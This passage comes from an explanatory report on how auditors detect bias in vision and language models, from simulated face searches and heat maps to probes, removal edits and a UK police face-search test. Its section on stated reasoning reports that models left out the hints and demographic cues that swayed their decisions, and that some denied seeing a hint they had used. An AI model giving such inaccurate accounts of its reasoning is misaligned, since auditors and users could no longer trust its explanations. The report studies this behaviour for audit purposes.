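Each combination of settings is a point θ in a six-dimensional space. The simulator renders an image for that point and sends it to the detector. The loss is 1 if the detector misses the face and 0 otherwise. The aim is to find points where the loss is 1.

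After each test, a statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the loss at every untested point. It assumes that similar settings give similar results. The assumed correlation between two points falls with the distance d between them as exp(−d² / 2ℓ²), where ℓ sets how far the influence of one result extends. Each estimate μ has a standard deviation σ, which is small near tested points and large far from them.

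The search then picks the point with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the loss there might exceed the highest loss found so far, b:

expected improvement = (μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − b) / σ

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share below z, as before. Suppose the search has already found one failure, so b is 1. Right beside that failure, the estimate might be 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives an expected improvement of 0.008. In an unexplored region, an estimate of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives 0.042. Among several known successes, an estimate of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives practically zero. The search would therefore try the unexplored region next, update its estimates and repeat. (The loss can't really exceed 1, but the Gaussian process treats it as a continuous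 quantity without limits, so the formula can still rank the points.)

After 800 samples, this search had found 724 failures across the four detectors, compared with 503 for random sampling. Its advantage was greatest for IBM's detector, which missed the fewest faces. The missed faces tended to have darker skin than the detected ones and, to a lesser extent, to look older. This tendency was weakest for IBM's detector, probably because the company had improved it after *Gender Shades*.

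As with the searches for flipped predictions, the 724 failures do not give a failure rate. The search may also exaggerate the link with skin type. If it finds a cluster of failures among darker faces and keeps sampling there, darker faces will dominate the list. After 1,000 samples, the link with skin type and age was apparent in the search's results but not in the random ones. McDuff, Cheng and Kapoor see this as a strength of the search, but it could equally mean that the link is weaker than the search suggests. A fresh random sample of lighter and darker faces in the same poses would show which explanation is right.

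Some of the failures may also be unavoidable, because a head turned by more than 90 degrees faces away from the camera. If all angles are equally likely, about 38% of the heads will be turned that far. The companies had not published detailed descriptions of their training data, so the researchers could not check whether darker or older faces were scarce in it.

### Replacing the simulator with an image generator

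Realistic three-dimensional heads are expensive to build, so McDuff, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models*, used a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce pictures that a second network cannot tell from real photographs. They trained it on 20,000 photographs of 1,367 people, with equal numbers of pictures of men and women from four groups that they called Black, South Asian, Northeast Asian and white. The search could set the race and gender of each new face, but not its pose or lighting.

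A search that rewards only failures may find one weakness and stay there. The 2019 version therefore maximised

(1 − α) × loss + α × distance from the nearest example already found

At α = 0.6, repeating a known failure scores 0.4, while a failure at a distance of 0.5 from any earlier example scores 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The search found the most failures at this value, and the researchers report that it found almost 50% more than random sampling. However, the graph for this comparison shows α as 1, a value at which the formula would ignore failures, so either the graph or the formula is probably wrong.

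IBM's service missed 16.9% of the Black faces, more than four times its rate for white faces. It also missed 7.6% of the South Asian faces and 4.0% of the Northeast Asian ones. It made the most gender errors on Northeast Asian faces, getting 20% wrong. The other service, SightEngine, also made the most gender errors on Northeast Asian faces (5.9%), but it missed no Black or South Asian faces. McDuff and colleagues conclude that both services did significantly worse on African and South Asian faces, but only some of these results fit that conclusion.

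If the generator draws a man when the search specifies a woman, the test will count a correct answer as an error. To measure how often this happens, the study had five paid raters judge the gender of 400 generated faces. Most raters disagreed with the intended gender for seven faces, or 1.75%. That rate is small compared with IBM's overall gender error rate of 8.3%, but it could explain more than half of SightEngine's 2.8%. The raters did not judge race, so the study provides no similar check on the racial labels.

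### Separating skin tone from hair length

Researchers can test what causes a gap by using a generator to change one feature of a face while keeping the rest fixed. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, used StyleGAN2, a generator that turns a list of numbers into a face. Annotators rated 5,000 random faces for gender, skin tone, hair length and other attributes. For each attribute, the team then fitted a linear model to find the direction in which to change the numbers to alter that attribute.

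These directions overlapped. Moving towards shorter hair, for instance, also made faces look more masculine. With two attributes whose directions n have length 1, the overlap can be removed by using

new hair direction = n(hair) − [n(hair) · n(gender)] × n(gender)

The new direction is at right angles to the gender direction, so moving along it leaves the predicted gender unchanged. The team made 1,000 sets of eight matched faces, one for each combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Annotators rated these faces too, and the team used their ratings as the correct answers instead of the generator's settings. The experiment took about 520,000 ratings at 1.2 cents each, or about 48 cents per image, a small fraction of the cost of each FHIBE photograph.

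Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two programs to classify gender and tested them first on a recreation of the portraits from *Gender Shades*. Both did worst on darker-skinned women, as the commercial programs had. On the matched faces, however, skin tone had a negligible effect, and errors depended instead on gender, hair length, age, facial hair and make-up. They think the portraits had misled auditors because hardly any of the lighter-skinned women in them had short hair. A program that mistakes short-haired women for men would then make most of its errors on darker-skinned women.

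On their own, the portrait results suggest adding pictures of darker-skinned women to the training set. The results for the matched faces suggest instead that the set has too few short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, as well as too few children, teenagers and possibly older people. The team did not retrain the programs to find out which change works better.

The finding about skin tone is also less certain than it looks, because the generator tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman. The earrings may have helped the programs recognise darker-skinned women and so hidden a real effect of skin tone. The annotators had not rated earrings, so the analysis could not correct for them. The generator also often gave long-haired men beards, which probably explains why longer hair did not cause more errors on men.

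### Editing real photographs

More recent tools start from real photographs. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) used one model to caption a photograph and a language model to change one thing in the caption, such as the background or an adjective. An image generator then altered the photograph to match. Researchers did not have to list the changes in advance. On photographs from 15 ImageNet categories, the edits lowered the accuracy of four classifiers by 4.2 to 8.0 percentage points. Background changes had the largest effect.

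The generator might have caused the drop by damaging the pictures. Prabhu and colleagues tested this by having it reproduce the photographs without any edits, and accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. That is a weak test, because edited pictures differ much more from the originals than reproductions do. Pictures edited by swapping a random word in the caption provide a better comparison. By a standard measure, these differed from the originals almost as much as the main set did, but accuracy fell less than on the main set for all classifiers except one, whose accuracy rose slightly.

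Some edits also changed the right answer. In a sample of 50 edited pictures, human raters thought the original label was still plausible about 95% of the time. If the classifiers were marked wrong on the other 5% because the labelled object was no longer there, that would account for roughly three or four points of the drop.

In one example, a classifier recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but failed to recognise it after the tool changed the dogs into schnauzers. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that few schnauzers pulled sleds in the training photographs. This is plausible, and anyone with the photographs could check it by counting the breeds that pull sleds.

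In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (July 2026), Fathi, Ayar and colleagues tested diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. To classify a picture with such a model, a tester adds noise to it, has the model predict the noise under each of several captions, and picks the caption that gives the smallest error. The researchers used pictures of two objects, such as a carrot and an eggplant, with captions such as "an orange carrot and another object" and "a purple carrot and another object". The model picked the named object's correct colour 21% of the time and the other object's colour 64% of the time. Apparently the word "carrot" already implies orange, so the model matches the colour word to the eggplant.

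When the objects had unnatural colours, such as purple bananas, the model was right 62% of the time and picked the other object's colour only 34% of the time. Purple bananas are surely much rarer than yellow ones in the training data, so the model did worse on the common case. Treating every failure as a sign of missing data would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion. The comparison isn't perfect, because a different generator made the unnatural pictures and they seem to have been easier. The model named the colour of a single object correctly in all of the unnatural pictures, but in only 78% of the natural ones.

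### From a failure to a gap in the data

Suppose an auditor renders 1,000 faces for each combination of three skin tones and three kinds of light, keeping everything else the same. The table below shows invented figures for the share of faces that a face detector misses.

| | Bright light | Indoor light | Dim light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 2% | 3% | 8% |
| Medium skin | 2% | 4% | 12% |
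| Darker skin | 3% | 6% | 35% |

In bright light, the detector's miss rate is 1 percentage point higher for darker faces than for lighter ones. Dim light raises the miss rate for lighter faces by 6 points. If these effects added up, the detector would miss about 9% of darker faces in dim light, but it misses 35%. A shortage of dimly lit darker faces in the training set would explain the difference, but so would several other things.

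The task may be harder, because a dark face in a dark room stands out less from its background and training cannot recover detail that a picture does not contain. The auditor could test this by brightening the wall behind the face, or by dimming the light on paler faces until they contrast equally little with the background. If the detector then also misses about a third of the paler faces, low contrast is probably the cause. The auditor could also ask people to find the faces. If they find them easily, the pictures contain enough information, though the detector may need more examples to learn to use it.

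Poor labels could have the same effect. If annotators overlooked dark faces in dim photographs, they taught the detector to treat those faces as background. The training set might then contain plenty of suitable photographs, and the remedy would be to correct the labels.

The errors might also come from the simulator, which may draw dark skin unrealistically in dim light. Testing the model on real photographs can settle this, and few are needed once the simulated tests have identified which conditions to check. About 36 photographs of each kind are enough to tell an error rate of 35% from one of 9%, by the sample-size formula given earlier.

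Sometimes a model fails a controlled test because of how it turns its calculations into an answer. The diffusion classifier of Fathi and colleagues adds up errors over the whole picture, so large areas count for more whatever they show. When the researchers gave the backgrounds a conflicting texture, the classifier's accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. The accuracy of a version of CLIP, which does not score captions in this way, fell from 98% to 90%. A different scoring rule might help more than new training data.

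A determined search can find failures even where the training data has no obvious gap. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, trained networks on half a million rendered pictures of objects. They chose the camera and light settings evenly at random, so no part of the range was missing and no setting was linked to any label. They then searched for mistakes near pictures that a network had classified correctly. In 71% of cases they found one by moving the camera an average of only 1.83%. Changing the light produced a mistake in 42% of cases. A single failure is therefore poor evidence of a gap. Auditors can get better evidence by finding a region where a random sample shows many more errors than in neighbouring regions.

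### Confirming a gap

The most direct check is to count the training examples that combine the conditions in question. Suppose the face detector in the example learned from 100,000 photographs, with darker faces in 10% and dim light in 10%. If the two conditions were unrelated, about 1,000 photographs would show both. A count of only 40 would confirm that darker faces in dim light are rare in the training data, even though neither separate total looks alarming.

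Counting the training photographs can show that darker faces in dim light are rare, but not that their rarity caused the model's failures. To test that, the developer needs to add more of these photographs, retrain the model and test it again. The developer should also train a second copy of the model with the same number of extra photographs of other kinds, because more data of any sort may help. If misses among darker faces in dim light fall from 35% to 12% in the first copy but only to 33% in the second, the shortage was very likely part of the cause. The developer should repeat the training with several random seeds, since models trained on identical data can differ. Checking the old labels is also worthwhile, because correctly labelled new photographs could make up for badly labelled old ones.

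Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues (2017), in *Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems*, deliberately created gaps in training data to test whether they led to failures. They rendered 30 artificial people and trained two networks, AlexNet and the deeper VGG-16, to recognise them. When the training pictures showed heads turned by no more than 45 degrees, both networks did well within that range and much worse outside it. When most training pictures faced the camera, AlexNet's overall accuracy fell only from 99.98% to 99.23%, but its accuracy on heads turned far to the side dropped sharply.

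In another test, the training pictures showed heads turned only 45 degrees to the left or right. AlexNet recognised 51.8% of the test pictures and VGG-16 recognised 70.5%. After the researchers added front-facing pictures and retrained the models, the figures rose to 69.3% and 81.9%. VGG-16 then recognised every face between the two original angles, but AlexNet still failed at angles between those in its training set. The same gap can therefore affect one model more than another.

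Some gaps in the training data had little effect on accuracy. Networks trained only on faces lit from one side still recognised 94% to 96% of faces lit from all the tested directions. The simulator left out hard shadows, which may have made the task easier, but AlexNet also performed well in a similar test with real photographs. The results for missing angles also held for real photographs, although these tests involved only 30 people and the researchers describe them as a proof of concept.

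In one experiment, half of the people in the training set faced only left and the other half faced only right, so the set as a whole covered every angle. The networks trained on it still did badly on each person's unseen side, and only slightly better than if everyone had faced the same way. Counting angles would not have revealed this gap, because the training set was missing combinations of person and angle.

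*Can Synthetic Faces Undo the Damage of Dataset Bias To Face Recognition*, a follow-up by Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues (2018), measured the benefit of adding artificial faces to a large set of real ones. The researchers trained a network first on rendered faces with varied poses, expressions and lighting, and then on real photographs. The table gives the network's results on three sets of real photographs. The figures are accuracies, except for IJB-A, where the figure is the share of matching pairs the network accepted when it also accepted 10% of non-matching pairs.

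| Training data | Multi-PIE | LFW | IJB-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial faces only | 88.9% | 80.1% | 62.5% |
| All real photographs | 91.2% | 94.1% | 86.8% |
| Artificial faces, then all real photographs | 95.4% | 96.0% | 92.4% |
| Artificial faces, then a quarter of the real photographs | 91.7% | 93.8% | 85.6% |

The artificial faces helped on all three sets and nearly made up for the loss of three quarters of the real photographs. Ordinary ways of enlarging a dataset, such as altering existing pictures, helped less. This suggests that the artificial faces supplied something the real photographs lacked. But the artificial faces differed from the real photographs in many ways at once, so these overall scores do not show which gap in the real photographs mattered most.

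Retraining a model with its failures added to the training data does not always make it robust. Madan and colleagues added 20,000 failures to 100,000 training cases of simple artificial data, each consisting of 100 numbers, but their search could still find a failure near every correctly classified case. In a version with 20 numbers per case, networks could become much more robust once the training set was large enough, though this depended heavily on their starting weights. If retraining fails, that doesn't prove the original data was sufficient, because the developer may have added too little.

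### Limits of artificial tests

Artificial faces can also differ greatly from real ones. In the first row of the table above, a network trained only on artificial faces accepted 62.5% of true matches on IJB-A, 24 percentage points fewer than one trained on real photographs. A model that fails on artificial pictures may likewise do well on real ones, or the reverse. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) gives more encouraging results. It presents a general simulator for testing vision models and reports that findings from the simulator also held in the physical world. A particular failure found in simulation, such as a pedestrian detector missing people at night, still needs to be checked on real pictures.

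Image generators can have coverage gaps too. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that StyleGAN2 tended to produce white-looking faces unless they steered it away from them, because its training photographs were skewed. If a generator and the model under test both learned from similar pictures, the generator may be bad at drawing the same cases that are missing from the model's training data. A generator may also change more than the auditor intended. When Prabhu and colleagues changed "woman" to "lifeguard" in a caption, the generator they used changed the person's apparent gender and added muscles.

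One way to avoid these problems is to edit a picture's embedding instead of the picture. In *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, Baia and Cavallaro (2025) subtracted concepts such as "driver's licence" from the embedding and checked whether a classifier changed its decision about whether the photograph was private. For one dataset, the concepts that mattered were mostly about nudity and intimacy, while for another they included documents, cars and phones. They infer that the first dataset covers a narrow range of private content. This inference partly describes the data directly, since they took the concepts from the dataset's own pictures. A changed decision is also weak evidence by itself, because at least one of 200 random changes to each picture reversed the decision with moderate confidence for 22% of the private pictures in the first dataset and 46% in the second.

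These methods can test only the features that a person or another model has selected to vary. The artificial head of McDuff, Cheng and Kapoor could not have revealed the problems with bald or partly hidden people that appeared in FHIBE, because neither trait was among its six features. Taking the changes from captions adds more features to test, but still tends to leave out those that are hard to describe.

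## Can bias be found inside a model or in its own explanations?

Most of the methods so far study only a model's answers. An auditor who has the weights can also record the numbers that a network computes between input and answer, or change some of them and see whether the answer changes. Goyal and colleagues' simulation suggested that this adds little when the aim is only to measure a gap between groups. It helps more in explaining a gap. For example, if a model finds more eye disease in old people, an auditor may want to know whether it responds to signs of the disease or to signs of age.

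### Heat maps and a tag in the corner

A heat map colours each pixel of a picture by how much it contributed to the model's answer. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, made theirs by starting from the final score and working backwards through the network. Each unit j hands its relevance R back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

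Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j. If a unit with a relevance of 6 received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes 4 back to the first and 2 to the second. The total relevance stays the same at each step, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the original score.

Researchers compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier on a standard set of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older program's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the photograph's source. Nobody had noticed that these tags appeared mainly on horse pictures. Comparing the same pictures with and without the tag confirmed that the older program relied on it. Its confidence that a picture showed a horse fell sharply when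 the tag was cut out, and its answer for a picture of a Ferrari changed from "car" to "horse" when the tag was pasted in.

Reading thousands of heat maps is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work. They computed a heat map for every picture in a class, shrank the maps to the same size, clustered them, and looked for clearly separate clusters. The horse pictures formed four clusters. In one, the program had relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two contained pictures with tags, in portrait and landscape format. Unlike slice discovery, this method can reveal that a model relies on the wrong features even if this has not yet caused any errors.

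It also showed that the neural network had learned to treat plain blue padding as a sign of an aeroplane, which people had missed when they examined its heat maps by hand. The network needed square pictures, so the developers had padded the edges, and the padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue.

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. If the map highlights a face, the reason could be skin tone, hair or make-up. People also misread these maps. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on captioned pictures and removed the captions to check whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. They showed 50 people heat maps made by two existing methods and asked how important the picture and the caption had been. The answers were right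 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and people were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

### Measuring the influence of a concept

Kim and colleagues proposed letting the auditor choose a concept, such as "female", and measuring how much it influences an answer. The auditor collects pictures that show the concept and some random pictures, runs them all through the network, and records the numbers in one layer. A simple classifier then learns to separate the two sets. The direction v at right angles to its boundary, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector. For a picture x,

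influence of the concept = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) stands for the numbers in that layer, h is the score for a label such as "apron", and ∇h is the slope of that score as each number changes. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, the slopes are 2 and −1, and v is (0.6, 0.8). The influence is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "female" would raise the "apron" score. The method reports the share of pictures with a given label for which the influence is positive.

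Even a random set of pictures produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues typically repeated the procedure 500 times with different random pictures. They kept a concept only if its results differed consistently from 50%. In two widely used image classifiers, the "female" concept was highly relevant to "apron", and a racial concept was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although neither network had learned labels for sex or race.

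The final figure counts only whether the influence is positive, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every picture would score 100%. The direction may also represent something that accompanies the concept. If most of the women in the example pictures have long hair, the direction for "female" may partly represent long hair. Attackers can also deliberately mislead explanation tools, as *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) illustrates with attacks on concept vectors.

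### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal numbers to predict something such as a person's sex. Researchers usually report its success as an AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the probe separates the groups perfectly.

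Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, examined when these probes give misleading results. They probed six downloadable language models, mostly small and old, for information about gender, race, religion and age. The probes' AUC was close to 1 when every sentence contained a demographic word, as in "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". It fell to between 0.55 and 0.75 for the same models when many sentences had no such word, as in ordinary text.

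Their explanation is mostly arithmetic. If a share α of the sentences contains a demographic word, the best possible result is

AUC = α² × Φ(s / √2) + 2α(1 − α) × Φ(s / (2√2)) + (1 − α)² / 2

Here s is the distance between the two groups' clusters inside the model, measured in standard deviations, and Φ is the bell-curve share used earlier. The terms cover pairs in which both sentences, one sentence or neither contains a demographic word. In every model tested, s was above 8, which makes both Φ terms almost exactly 1. If 30% of sentences contain such a word, the AUC can be at most 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245, or about 0.76. In the 49% of pairs where neither sentence contains one, the probe can only guess. If the neutral sentences lie midway between the two clusters, as this limit assumes, a more complicated probe cannot exceed it.

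A small audit can therefore miss information that the model clearly holds. If 5% of sentences contain a demographic word, the formula implies that an auditor needs about 870 test sentences for an 80% chance of detecting the signal at the 5% significance level. Hai and Li found that chance results vary more when auditors use the same sentences in turn for training and testing, as most do. Their correction would roughly double the number of sentences needed. A test with 100 sentences is underpowered, so a failed probe does not show that the model is unbiased.

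A successful probe can also be misleading. A language model must distinguish "he" from "she" to work well, so an AUC of 1 on sentences with these pronouns shows that the model represents gender, but not whether gender affects its decisions.

### Race in X-rays

Medical images provide the best-known example of this difference. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, where radiologists generally believe nobody can see it. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

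The researchers could not find out how the networks predicted race from X-rays. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with all of it, and still beat chance when the researchers shrank the picture to 4 by 4 pixels. Heat maps did not highlight any particular region. A developer therefore cannot simply crop or blur race out of an X-ray. Other kinds of scan may differ, since *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could read age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less well and apparently through confounders.

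Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they found no new racial gap in diagnostic accuracy. But they also write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different results for different groups, citing earlier reports of such gaps, including under-diagnosis of Black patients. That claim goes beyond their experiments, which show that a network trained to recognise race can detect it in an image. A network trained to recognise disease may ignore that information.

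Researchers have tested disease models by freezing the network and training a new final layer to predict race from its internal numbers. The new layer could predict race, but *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains why this does not establish whether the original network uses race to predict disease. Suppose a network's last layer receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Disease depends on their sum and race on their difference, and the sum and the difference are unrelated. A new final layer can predict race perfectly by subtracting one number from the other, but the original final layer adds them, so its disease score carries no information about race.

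*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reports that models trained to detect a single disease held about as much information about race as a network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. If training for diagnosis had made them rely on race, they should have held more. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) argues instead that encoded age, race and sex lead to unfair gaps. But it measures encoding by training a new final layer, which has the weakness that Glocker and colleagues describe.

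### Removing information to test whether a model uses it

To find out whether a model uses some information, an auditor can remove it and see what changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied this idea to language models and found that a probe's success did not show that a model used the information. In the simplest version, d is the direction of length 1 that separates the groups, and the auditor replaces each set of internal numbers x with

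x − (x · d) × d

which leaves every case with the same value, zero, along d.

Deleting any direction may do some damage, so the result needs a control. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that, with one older removal method, deleting random directions did more harm than deleting the relevant ones in two of three cases. More precise methods did not have this problem. They also passed a second check, in which performance recovered once the researchers restored the missing information.

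Bias is also harder to identify in medical images, because ageing and disease can look alike. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, studied classifiers built on six large image models, some for photographs of the retina and others for chest X-rays. Removing the directions for age and sex made the diagnoses less accurate in all 12 combinations of model and disease. The classifiers might have been treating old age as a sign of disease, which would lead them to wrongly flag healthy old people. Or removing age might also have removed real signs of disease, because glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc.

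To distinguish these explanations, Sharma paired each patient with a healthy person of similar age, retrained the classifier on the pairs, and removed the directions again. Age no longer predicts disease in these pairs, so a classifier gains nothing by relying on it. If removal still does harm, it must be destroying real signs of disease. As a control, Sharma removed directions calculated after shuffling ages and sexes among the patients.

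In one glaucoma dataset, removing age and sex from everyone's data lowered the AUC by 0.032 to 0.090, depending on the model. Among 79 pairs matched by age, the removal no longer measurably lowered the AUC. For some other combinations, including an enlarged heart on X-rays, a small drop remained after matching by age but disappeared after matching by sex as well. Sharma concludes that the classifiers were using age and sex as shortcuts.

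However, the test can miss real overlap. In one check, Sharma altered the data so that signs of disease partly coincided with signs of age. The total harm from removal rose from 0.022 to 0.081, but the matched test showed an excess of only 0.004, below the 0.005 it can reliably distinguish from zero. So some of the harm Sharma attributes to shortcuts may have come from losing signs of disease.

Removal can also be incomplete. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, removed what a linear probe could read about age, sex and race from chest X-ray embeddings, then trained classifiers on the result. With one image model, patients under 40 had been 16.7 percentage points more likely than the largest age group to have a disease missed, and the removal reduced this gap to 5.4 points. With a second model, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. These reductions suggest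 that the classifiers had relied on age. With the first model, patients over 80 went from a slight advantage to a slight disadvantage. The change in the gap between Black and white patients was too uncertain to interpret. After the removal, a more flexible probe could still identify sex almost perfectly from the second model's embeddings (AUC 0.994). If a gap remains after the removal, the classifier may therefore still be using the attribute in a form that was not removed.

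### Editing race and sex in hiring models

Karvonen and Marks used a similar intervention to reduce the hiring bias they had found in paired tests. The gaps of up to about 12 percentage points described earlier are averages over four warnings against bias, which ranged from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. The largest gap with a single warning was 15 points.

To find the direction for race, they ran short invented texts about white and Black people through a model and took the difference between the average internal numbers for the two groups, after adjusting for how much each number normally varies. They did the same for sex. Setting these directions to zero badly damaged some models, so they used the midpoint between the groups instead:

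v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v is the model's internal state, u is the direction scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint. If one group averages 4 along u and the other −2, b is 1, and every applicant gets that value. The researchers made this change at every word and in every layer.

Editing the four downloadable models typically brought gaps below 1 percentage point, and always below 2.5. In settings that had shown little bias, the edit changed the share of candidates the models accepted by at most 1.8 points. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in two versions of Google's Gemma 3.

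Neutralising the direction for race also greatly reduced the gap on the résumés without names, where the only clue to race was a link to a historically Black or mostly white college. A college also suggests prestige and region, so the paired test alone could not show that the models were responding to race. But Karvonen and Marks had found the direction in texts unrelated to these colleges, so the smaller gap is better evidence that the models used race than any probe can provide.

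An outsider cannot repeat this on a closed model such as GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, because only the company that owns the model can edit it.

### What the stated reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not reveal bias in the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added text that hinted at a particular answer. The hint changed what models answered, but their written reasoning did not refer to it, as *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts. Some later models, trained to reason at length, even denied seeing a hint that they had evidently used. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes a manual review of 1,040 biased answers, in which models almost never mentioned what had biased them. *A Closer Look at Bias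 and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) reports that models that also process images are even less likely to mention a bias that comes from a picture than one that comes from text.

Karvonen and Marks found the same omission in hiring. They examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the applicant's apparent race or sex, and the model's reasoning never mentioned either. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Even if that is right, an auditor who reads such reasoning will not learn from it that the hint mattered.

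Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, developed an automatic search for biases that models act on but do not mention. It needs only the ability to query the model, and nobody has to list the biases in advance. A language model reads 30 typical cases, such as loan applications, and suggests features that might affect the decision. For each feature, it writes two versions of many cases, one with the feature strengthened and one with it weakened or removed. The audited model decides both versions. If b decisions flip in favour of the feature and c flip against it, then

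z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

measures how lopsided the flips are. With 70 flips one way and 30 the other, z is 4, which would happen by chance about once in 16,000 tests. The researchers corrected for the number of features tested and stopped early when a result was already clear or hopeless, which saved about a third of the queries.

Another language model then reads the reasoning in the cases where the decision flipped. If the reasoning cites the feature as grounds for the decision in more than 30% of these cases, the search drops the feature. The remaining features change decisions, but the tested model mostly leaves them out of its reasoning.

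The team tested seven models, all from 2025, on hiring, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application gave a minority religion instead of a majority one. Its explanations mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where changing the religion changed the decision. In others, they described the same debts as an insurmountable problem for one applicant and an acceptable risk for the other. All the gender and race biases that went unmentioned in the models' explanations favoured women and minorities. The search also found biases that nobody had been looking for, such as two versions of Gemma 3 preferring loan applications written in a formal tone, and QwQ-32B preferring job applicants who spoke Spanish when the job did not require it.

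To test the search, the team instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain features, either secretly or openly. The search found 85% of the secret biases and correctly dropped all the open ones. Planted biases may be easier to find than natural ones. The search also cannot find a feature that the language model does not propose, and the rewritten cases can differ in more than the intended feature. An automatic quality check removed 42% of the proposed features, mostly for reasons like this, and probably let some flawed ones through.

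The search also counts any discussion of a feature as disclosure, even a denial that the feature matters. Grok 4.1 Fast had no unmentioned biases in university admissions, largely because its answers mention race and sex so often. It mentioned one feature related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan cases, it sometimes called an applicant's background "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Such a statement helps to remove the feature from the list of unmentioned biases, whether or not it is true. Auditors still have to compare the decisions to find out whether the background mattered.

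## What have tests of systems in use found?

Auditors have also tested systems that police forces, hospitals and city governments were using to make decisions about people. Companies that make driving and medical imaging software rarely let outsiders test their products, so researchers in those fields have mostly tested similar models.

### The UK police face search

British police use face recognition to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a security camera, and the program returns the custody photographs that look most like it. According to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, forces run about 25,000 searches a month. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must review every possible match. The program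 is version 5.5 of FaceVACS-DBScan ID, made by the German company Cognitec.

The Home Office asked the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, to test the program, and NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. NPL used pictures of 401 people, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs. These included about 30,000 photographs of women and 30,000 of men from each of three groups, Asian, Black and white. The equal numbers avoided the problem in NIST's search test, where some groups had far more photographs in the gallery than others.

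In 3,513 searches, the gallery contained another photograph of the same person. With no threshold, the program ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them. In another 3,914 searches, the person was not in the gallery, so anyone the program returned was a false match. The false positive identification rate is the share of these 3,914 searches that returned at least one candidate above the threshold.

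| Threshold | Right person found, if present | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The figures newspapers quoted come from the 0.80 row. At that threshold, the rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so nearly all the false matches for Black people involved women. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%).

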